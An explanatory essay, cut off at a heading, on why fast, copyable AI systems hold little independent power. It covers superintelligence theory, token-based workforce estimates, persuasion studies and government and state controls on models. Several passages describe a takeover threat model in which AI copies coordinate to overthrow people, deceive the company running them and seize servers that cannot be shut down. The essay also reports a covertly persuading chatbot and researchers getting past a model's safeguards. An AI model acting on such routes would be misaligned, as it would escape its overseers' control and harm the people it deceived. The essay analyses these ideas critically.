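# Why current AI systems' speed and copyability have not yet given them dominance

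## What were speed and copying expected to give AI?

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text to read and write. They now also write software, search the web and do office work. They work much faster than people, and companies run millions of copies of them at once. Since the 1980s, researchers who expected machines to overtake humanity have cited speed and copying among their main reasons, yet today's models hold almost no power of their own.

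AI systems have power of their own, or independent power, if they can get and keep resources and bring about outcomes without the continuing permission of an owner or user. A model can matter a great deal to the world without having any independent power. Dominance is independent power so great that others cannot effectively resist it, like the power humans have over chimpanzees.

### Weights, copies and tokens

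A trained language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly each piece of an input influences the output. The larger of the two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Long words often break into several tokens. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives the example of "unbelievable", which may become "un", "believe" and "able". The model writes by predicting a likely next token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

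Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts the next token in a real text, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) estimates that training a leading model takes millions of GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), spread over weeks or months. Developers do this once per generation of model. Anyone with the resulting file of weights and a large enough computer can then run the model.

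A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, with its own task and working memory but the same weights as the others. Starting another takes no new learning, and it doesn't require a second file because one set of weights in a computer's memory can serve many sessions. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes DeepSeek's smaller model, which has 284 billion parameters, running on a single server. In one test, it handled requests from sixteen clients at the same time.

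Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, because the program has to work out the corrections as well as the prediction. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much computation as having it write 30 trillion. A session in which it writes 10,000 tokens, the length of a long report, takes about one three-billionth of the computation used in training.

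Copyability means that a trained model can run in as many instances as the available computing power allows. Each copy occupies hardware for as long as it runs, and the total use is large. Google's chief executive gave a figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times that of a year before, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Kaj Sotala, 2012) compares copying a digital mind with raising a child. A child needs two or three decades before it can do most productive work, and its first 18 years in the United States cost more than $216,000, whereas a digital mind that can already do the work needs only another machine to run a second copy.

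### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The best-known account of what speed and copying could do is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many general kinds of thinking. He distinguishes three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter on them, summarises all three.

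Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human mind can do, but at least a hundred times faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across very many kinds of thinking. It does best on work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence does not have to be faster than a person, but it can solve problems that people in practice cannot, much as people can solve problems that elephants and dolphins cannot.

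A speed advantage (doing the same mental work faster than a person) leads towards speed superintelligence, and copyability leads towards collective superintelligence. But both definitions also require competence. A program that does a tenth of what a human mind can do, a million times faster, is not a speed superintelligence. A million chatbots are a collective superintelligence only if together they outperform every other intelligent system.

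Speed and numbers also help in different ways. In an example from the reading group's guide, a person searching for a fact on the internet would find it ten times sooner if they worked at ten times normal speed, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide tentatively infers that a single fast mind can do at least everything a comparable group can. The most likely exception is a group whose members know different things, but copies of one model all start out knowing the same things.

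Bostrom distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do itself, its direct reach, from what it could eventually do by first building something better, its indirect reach. He argues that all three forms have equal indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the others. He says the same of present-day humanity, supposing that people will one day manage to build a superintelligence. The direct reaches differ. Speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, while numbers suit tasks that can be divided or that need many skills and perspectives. Some problems may be solvable only by minds of higher quality, however many ordinary minds work on them. The present lack of power of today's systems is therefore evidence about their direct reach, but much weaker evidence about what they might become after several rounds of improvement, which was always a good part of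 the worry.

Bostrom lists ten advantages of digital minds, which the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Five come from hardware: faster components, faster signals between them, room for many more components than fit in a skull, more storage, and greater reliability. The other five come from software: easy editing, duplication, shared goals among copies, shared memory, and new modules built for particular kinds of thinking. Copies with the same goals would avoid the quarrels of human groups, and a billion copies with shared memory could each hour pool what they had learned. Current models share memory only weakly. Their weights ordinarily stay fixed while they run, so what one copy works out reaches another mostly as written text.

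The speed claim rests on a comparison between neurons and microprocessors. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike and still estimates that thinking could be 10,000 times faster than a human's. Yudkowsky and Soares use this estimate to show what is physically possible with human-style thinking. It doesn't measure any existing model, and a chip that has to use billions of weights for each token loses much of its speed advantage.

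In a short 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that better mental architecture and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, may matter more than processing power and memory.

### A population of copies

In the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson worked out what copying might do to an economy if human minds could be transferred to computers as "uploads". As Sotala reports the argument, employers could copy whichever mind would work for the lowest wage until demand for that kind of worker ran out, so copyable workers could quickly come to dominate large parts of the economy. Each would be poor, but together they would control a lot of wealth. Whether they could use it would depend on how well they cooperated.

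Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put numbers on the idea in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people. His starting point is that whoever trains the first human-level AI must already have an enormous amount of computing power, and can turn it to running copies once the training is over. He took his quantities from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation that such an AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. On his assumptions training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and running one copy at the pace of a human worker takes 10¹⁴ FLOP each second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time:

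$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

That amounts to about 300 million copies running for a year, or "several hundred million" in Karnofsky's wording. He says this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that this would only be the beginning, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same machines.

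The inputs are rough. The calculation assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central figure without changing the training compute would cut the population to about 30 million, though Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions taken together would raise it. The result depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute, so an AI that takes more compute to train but no more to run starts out with more copies.

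This result depends on Karnofsky's assumption of a system that can do "more-or-less the same intellectual tasks as a human", by which he means anything that a person working remotely from a computer could do. Such a system would have general competence, the ability to carry out the wide range of tasks, including long and unfamiliar ones, that a capable person can. Without it, the comparison with Google's staff fails, because three hundred million copies of a program that answers questions well but cannot do an employee's job would not be equivalent to a thousand Googles.

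Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate with one another to overthrow people, and he leaves the question of why they would want to for later posts. The AIs would also need to obtain property and servers that people cannot shut down. He thinks a large population of AIs would find a way, for instance by recruiting human allies or deceiving the company whose machines it runs on. He only sketches these possible routes, whereas he calculates the size of the AI population.

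### The chimpanzee comparison

A comparison with other apes underlies much of this expectation. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that humanity owes its position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. The human brain is only about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees' survival depends on what humans decide. If such a modest cognitive difference came with total dominance, the argument goes, a comparable lead over humans could make AI dominant too, and AI would also have the advantages of speed and copying.

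*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the human case is only one example. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them. There seems to be no general rule that the smartest animal dominates, so the human case looks more like crossing a threshold than reaching the top of a smooth scale. Even the link between human intelligence and power is not straightforward, since people with modern brains lived for a long time without anything like their present power.

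The comparison between humans and chimpanzees also can't show how much speed and copying are worth on their own. Humans got ahead by doing something chimpanzees could not do or could barely do, whether that was individual intelligence or building up knowledge over generations, rather than by thinking the same thoughts faster or being a larger number of equally able apes. The comparison is therefore evidence about the effect of greater competence, with speed and copying added as extra advantages.

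### The argument from today's systems

The puzzle in the opening paragraph is easily turned into an argument against the whole expectation:

1. Speed and copying bring AI systems dominance over people.
2. Today's AI systems are fast and run in very many copies.
3. Today's AI systems do not dominate people.
4. So speed and copying matter less than people expected.

Bostrom and Karnofsky were describing systems with human-level competence. Bostrom's speed superintelligence can do all that a human can, and Karnofsky's copies can each do a remote worker's job. In Sotala's account, a small edge in speed likewise wins out over minds "with equal skills and resources", and Hanson's copies are already workers. Premise 1 omits this condition. With the condition restored, the premise is that speed and copying bring dominance to systems that can already do roughly the intellectual work of a person. Points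 2 and 3 would refute a premise about every fast and copyable system, but they don't refute this narrower one on their own. The critic also has to argue that today's systems have general competence.

If people explain every failure of AI to take over by saying it is "not competent enough yet", no observation could count against their claim. This defence is useful only if they say in advance what level of competence would be enough and how to recognise it. Karnofsky's remote worker is at least a standard that people can check.

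Four competing explanations could account for why today's AI systems are fast and numerous but not dominant, and more than one may be right. The multiplier view is that speed and copies multiply the competence a system has but cannot replace competence it lacks. In an example from the writer Vernor Vinge, a dog's mind run at enormous speed is still a dog's mind. The threshold view adds that speed and copies bring little power until general competence passes some level, and much more after that. On the ownership view, AI systems hold little power because people own them, decide what they may do and collect the gains. On the too-early view, the conditions under which speed and copies were supposed to bring dominance have not yet held, or have not held for long enough to test the claim.

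## How fast are today's AI systems, and how many run at once?

The argument from today's systems rests on the premise that they are fast and numerous. They are, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Most leading models write several times faster than a person thinks. The best estimate of how many systems one company runs, measured in human working days, is in the millions, with a huge margin of error.

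### Writing speed and finished work

The usual measure of a model's speed is the number of tokens it writes each second. For the human side, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, takes a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, since people think far more than they say or write. At three quarters of a word per token, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces

$$100 \times 60 \times 0.75 = 4{,}500\ \text{words a minute},$$

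about 12 times the human figure.

Most leading models ran more slowly than that in mid-2026. The table combines spot checks from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a figure from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, and a ranking from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026).

| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of human thinking speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
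| GPT-5.5 | 30–35 | 1,350–1,575 | about 4 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40–45 | 1,800–2,025 | about 5 | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50–60 | 2,250–2,700 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 9 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 10,000 | 26 | MEO Advisors |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 48,000 | 127 | MEO Advisors |

Only Inception's Mercury 2 passes the hundredfold mark in Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence, and only in how fast it writes text. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was four times as fast as other frontier models, which fits the table. He said Google had also built a version twelve times as fast.

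Models read much faster than they write, because they process the whole input in parallel but produce their answer one token at a time. Epoch AI calculated how fast Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, could read on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Under ideal conditions, the rack needs about a millisecond of computing to process 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words. A person reading 380 words a minute would need 16 minutes. So the speed advantage is largest in work that is mostly reading, such as searching a large archive.

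A twelvefold lead in writing speed doesn't mean a model finishes work twelve times as fast, because it often uses more tokens on a task than a person would. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has given models software tasks that take human programmers a known time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so the model used roughly 3 to 33 times as many. One copy writing in sequence at 100 tokens a second would take between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours to produce them, compared with the person's hour. The ratio depends on the task, and in translation GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would imply.

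Models can take a long time on tasks that involve operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated timing runs on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate ordinary software. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A model writing 100 tokens a second without pause would produce 240,000 tokens in 40 minutes, equivalent to a full working day of human thought by Epoch's thinking-speed figure. Models presumably spend some of the task time waiting for the software to respond.

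Users also give up speed when they want the best answers. Many models have settings for how long they reason before answering. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the four fastest entries all run at low settings, led by GPT-6 Luna at 0.6 minutes a task. The four highest-scoring entries are versions of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at high settings or above.

### From tokens to digital workers

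In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to express OpenAI's output as a number of digital workers. One digital worker is the AI output that matches a person's working day, on tasks the AI can do. Epoch divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a day.

One of Epoch's two estimates of OpenAI's output starts from its hardware. OpenAI had set aside chips equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s for running models. Because such chips do useful work only 5 to 30% of the time, Epoch put their capacity at about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, because each of the 50 to 300 billion parameters it uses needs two operations. Dividing the daily capacity by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

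The other approach estimates daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message. Adding a quarter of that for use in other companies' software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The human side is harder. At 380 words a minute for eight hours, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to

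$$\frac{19\ \text{trillion}}{240{,}000} \approx 80\ \text{million digital workers}.$$

But this calculation assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth a token of human thought. METR's tasks allow a more direct comparison. If GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, it uses 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, and the same 19 trillion tokens amount to between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers. Epoch combined the two conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

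The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, and much of the uncertainty comes from converting model tokens into human work. METR's tasks are all software tasks of a kind that models do comparatively well, so the conversion may overstate how much other work the models could do. On tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do at all, it couldn't have replaced a worker however many tokens it generated.

The number of digital workers also differs from the number of copies running at once. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each session writes 30 to 100 tokens a second, roughly 2 to 7 million copies were writing at an average moment. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. That equals 18 digital workers by the thinking-speed conversion, but only 0.5 to 5 by the conversion based on METR's tasks.

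An older method, used in part for the inputs to Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies, compares computing power with the brain's. It gives a much smaller number here. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which is very uncertain, it does about 9 × 10¹⁹ a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch describes its own estimate as around 500 times larger, though its 7 million is 70 times 100,000.

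The gap arises because a model uses so little computation per token. To write at the speed of human thought, about 8.4 tokens a second, GPT-5 needs between 0.8 and 5 trillion FLOP a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the figure for the brain. The brain method assumes that a digital worker must do as much computing as a human brain, while the token method counts output that does the same job equally, however little computing it took. For the narrow question of how much work existing models can do, the token method seems better, since its results at least depend on how models perform on tasks.

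### Token volumes in 2026

Reported volumes have grown a lot since then. Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an article on why token statistics are hard to compare, puts China's daily total at 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion at the end of March 2026. The total passed 500 trillion in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

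Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Google's APIs, the connections through which other companies' software uses its models, handled about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported nearly 32 billion in its results of 28 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 46 trillion a day and more than four times the rate of a year before.

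Putting these volumes through Epoch's division gives enormous workforces:

| Volume | Tokens a day | Digital workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Digital workers at 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 19 trillion | 79 million | 2.4–24 million |
| Google's APIs, autumn 2026 | 46 trillion | 192 million | 5.8–58 million |
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 438 million | 13–131 million |
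| China, June 2026 | 500 trillion | 2.1 billion | 63–625 million |

The lower rows can't be read this way, as Google's two counts show. In May Pichai reported that Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, or 105 trillion a day, and 19 billion a minute through its APIs, or 27 trillion a day. The first total is almost four times the second. Huxiu suspects that China's 500 trillion a day is a broad count like Google's first. It also doubts that the 180 trillion a day reported by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can be compared directly with the national total. ByteDance's share would be 36%, which leaves surprisingly little for Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and all the other companies that run models in China.

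Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI counts only the tokens that models generate, but Epoch thinks Google's total very likely also includes the tokens they read. If models read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, which is close to the average in one large set of usage data, only about 11 trillion of Google's 105 trillion tokens a day are output. This also weakens one of the checks from 2025, in which Epoch judged 19 trillion tokens plausible for OpenAI because Google had reported about 35 trillion.

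The correction gets larger when models work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by themselves. An agent reads its instructions and earlier results, uses a program, then reads everything again with the new result added. TechNode names this as a cause of rising demand for computing. Typical software agents read about 25 tokens for each one they write. If that ratio held for all of China's 500 trillion tokens, 19 trillion would be output, the same as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone eight months earlier. China's actual ratio is unknown, and probably lower.

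Prices reflect the difference between reading and writing. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input stored from an earlier step, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Writing one token therefore costs as much as rereading fifty stored tokens.

Google's broad total also includes the summaries that its search engine writes above the results. Pichai said these summaries have over 2.5 billion users a month. Many of those users only want a link, but the tokens in a summary count toward the total whether or not anyone reads it.

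Converting tokens into workers can give odd results, as Meta's usage shows. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Based on the thinking-speed figure, that equals four extra full-time colleagues for each employee. The estimate based on METR's tasks is easier to believe, at between 0.125 and 1.25 colleagues.

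### What limits copying

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data from their memory, sets much of the limit on how many copies a machine can run. To write a token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so Epoch AI calculates that each pass through the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

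One pass through the model can produce the next token for many sessions, but the chips must also fetch each session's working memory of the text so far. That memory takes up about 280 megabytes per session at about 8,500 tokens of text. On Epoch's idealised figures, adding sessions raises a rack's total output up to about 870 sessions. Beyond that, the processors are fully occupied, so adding more sessions slows each one down without raising the total. With 25,000 tokens of text per session, the limit falls to about 130 sessions.

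A company can use a rack to run fewer copies quickly or more copies slowly, but it can't get the full benefit of speed and numbers at once. People who imagine millions of very fast minds usually assume that it can. Huxiu suggests that American companies may lean towards answering quickly and Chinese companies towards producing many tokens cheaply, which could explain part of the difference in token counts.

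Far fewer copies of an AI system can run at once when each is working on a long task. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could write if they all ran only Kimi K2.6. After adjusting for the inefficiencies of real hardware, it estimated 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, and 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which a software agent can easily reach. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that users accept, at most 570 million copies could run at once with the shorter input and about 14 million with the longer one. Existing hardware could therefore handle several hundred million short conversations at once, but not that many copies doing an employee's long tasks. Kimi K2.6 performs about as well as GPT-5 did in August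 2025, and the same chips could run fewer copies of a larger model.

Chips and electricity limit how many AI systems can run at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, in data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year before. The company forecasts low double-digit gigawatts for 2027. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI argues that once the leading companies have taken most of the available chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending annually.

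Running copies of a model also takes computing power that could be used to develop better models. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Using all of it to run copies, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would have multiplied the number of copies by only about 2.3 and stopped work on the next model.

Whether a task is worth giving to a copy depends on the price. At GPT-5's price of about $10 per million output tokens, Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging task would cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million, the same number of tokens would cost $5 to $50, which at the upper end is close to the engineer's wage. Astra may well need fewer tokens, since Artificial Analysis found that it used the fewest of any agent in its coding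 index. Even so, Pichai said in May that many companies were already using up their token budgets for the year.

There is good evidence that computing power is in short supply in 2026. Pichai told investors in July that Google continued to be "supply constrained". Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of using a chip rose about 30%. It also reported that Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. Anthropic has also cut users' quotas at peak hours, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Demand is much harder to measure than supply, and more efficient models could close part of the gap.

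In October Google withdrew all but its lightest model from free Gemini accounts. Rijo notes that the company gave no reason, so it may have wanted to sell subscriptions as much as to save chips.

### Comparison with the human workforce

By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI has 7 million digital workers, more than three times the 2.1 million people at the world's largest employer but only about 0.2% of the roughly 3.5 billion people in work. China's June total, taken at face value, would equal between 2% and 60% of the world's workers. If all of it involved as much reading as agents' work does, the range would be from below 0.1% to a little over 2%. Epoch AI concludes that, with 2025 hardware and costs, there would have been too few digital workers for explosive economic growth even if each could fully replace a person.

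Digital workers could still greatly outnumber the people in a single occupation. The leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people, not all of whom do research. Seven million digital workers would be 700 for each employee, so if the models could do all of a researcher's job, a small fraction of them would outnumber the people in the field. Epoch AI suggests they might then speed up AI research, which would allow companies to run even more of them. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 700 copies would contribute less than 700 different colleagues.

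## Do AI systems hold power of their own?

A count of digital workers measures how much work AI systems do, but not who sets the work, who keeps the proceeds or who can stop it. For today's systems, that is nearly always a person, a company or a government, though it's less clear why. Ownership may prevent AI systems from holding power, or owners may remain in control only because the systems are still too limited to manage without them.

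### Capability, influence and power

Discussions of AI use the word "power" for four different things. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Influence is its effect on what people believe or do. Lent power is authority that an owner, user or government gives a system and can take back. Independent power is power that a system holds without such permission.

A practical test of whether an AI system holds power of its own is whether it would keep its money and continue its project after its owner closed the account and shut down the server. To pass, the system would have to get and keep resources even when the people running it wanted them back. The source of its goal also matters, because a system that reaches a goal set by its user has extended the user's power.

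Programs that trade shares clearly hold no power of their own. They place orders far faster than any person could and account for a large part of the trading on US exchanges. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent out large numbers of unintended orders over about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The program moved the prices of many shares, but the positions and the losses were all Knight's, which shows that a system can do enormous damage without holding such power.

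### Influence through persuasion

Persuasion is a harder case, because a system that could talk people into acting for it might not need money or machines of its own. The best evidence on how well models persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

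| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Of these, 43 spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

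Much of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The experiment changed length and pace together, so it can't separate their effects, but it is a rare case of something like a pure speed advantage beating the best human competitors.

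In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

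Participants in these studies had agreed to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

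The two sets of results are compatible. A model can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention for fifteen minutes, but users choose what to talk about, and most of them don't open a chatbot to argue about economic policy. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so their influence should be visible, yet there is no evidence of it. This absence is weaker evidence than the field experiment, since a shift of a point or two would be hard to trace to a chatbot, but it does count against the idea that models already steer large numbers of people.

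In all these experiments, the researchers decided which side the model argued for. The influence therefore belonged to whoever wrote the instructions, and even a large effect would not have shown that the model had power of its own.

### Permission that others can withdraw

In June 2026 US export controls took two of the most capable models in the world out of use within days of their release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

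The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter to block the behaviour. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that it is hard to keep one company's model off the market while rivals offer something comparable. That is a fair point about the limits of government power, but the pressure to restore the models came from competition and a deal over safeguards, and nothing in the episode suggests that the models did anything to stay available.

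OpenAI faced a milder restriction when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary only in name. The administration had still not published the framework in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line and that "you can't give models the control over humans" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

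Having many copies didn't protect Fable 5. When one company runs every copy, one decision stops them all, whereas a government that wanted to stop a workforce of millions would have to deal with all those people. One decision can't stop models whose developers publish the weights, such as DeepSeek's, because nobody can recall the files once others have downloaded them. But each copy still runs on a machine that somebody owns and can turn off, so publishing the weights spreads control among more people without giving any to the model.

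The power people lend to AI systems can also grow in stages, and Utah offers an unusually explicit example. In autumn 2026 the state let Nolla Health use an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, which normally requires a licensed clinician. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only among preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

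ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system also needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, since a state can waive only its own rules.

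The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat stricter checks for such pilots in general. Two physicians must approve each early prescription, and the company can apply for lighter review only after the system has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. A severe failure puts every prescription back under human review. A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record throughout, and the company must carry insurance or cover the risk itself. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and taking part gives the company no property right or licence.

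So even the company has only conditional permission, and the AI system isn't a party to it. Other people can also contest that permission. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes how Utah's medical licensing board urged the state in April 2026 to suspend an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy has tightened the agreement for that pilot. Checks on each group of medicines can now loosen only after 250 prescriptions in that group, instead of 250 across all medicines.

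The Utah rules also make permission depend on competence. If people keep giving AI systems more authority as the systems prove reliable, then AI systems have little authority now partly because of what they can't yet do well. So it is hard to treat ownership and competence as wholly separate explanations.

### Property and contracts

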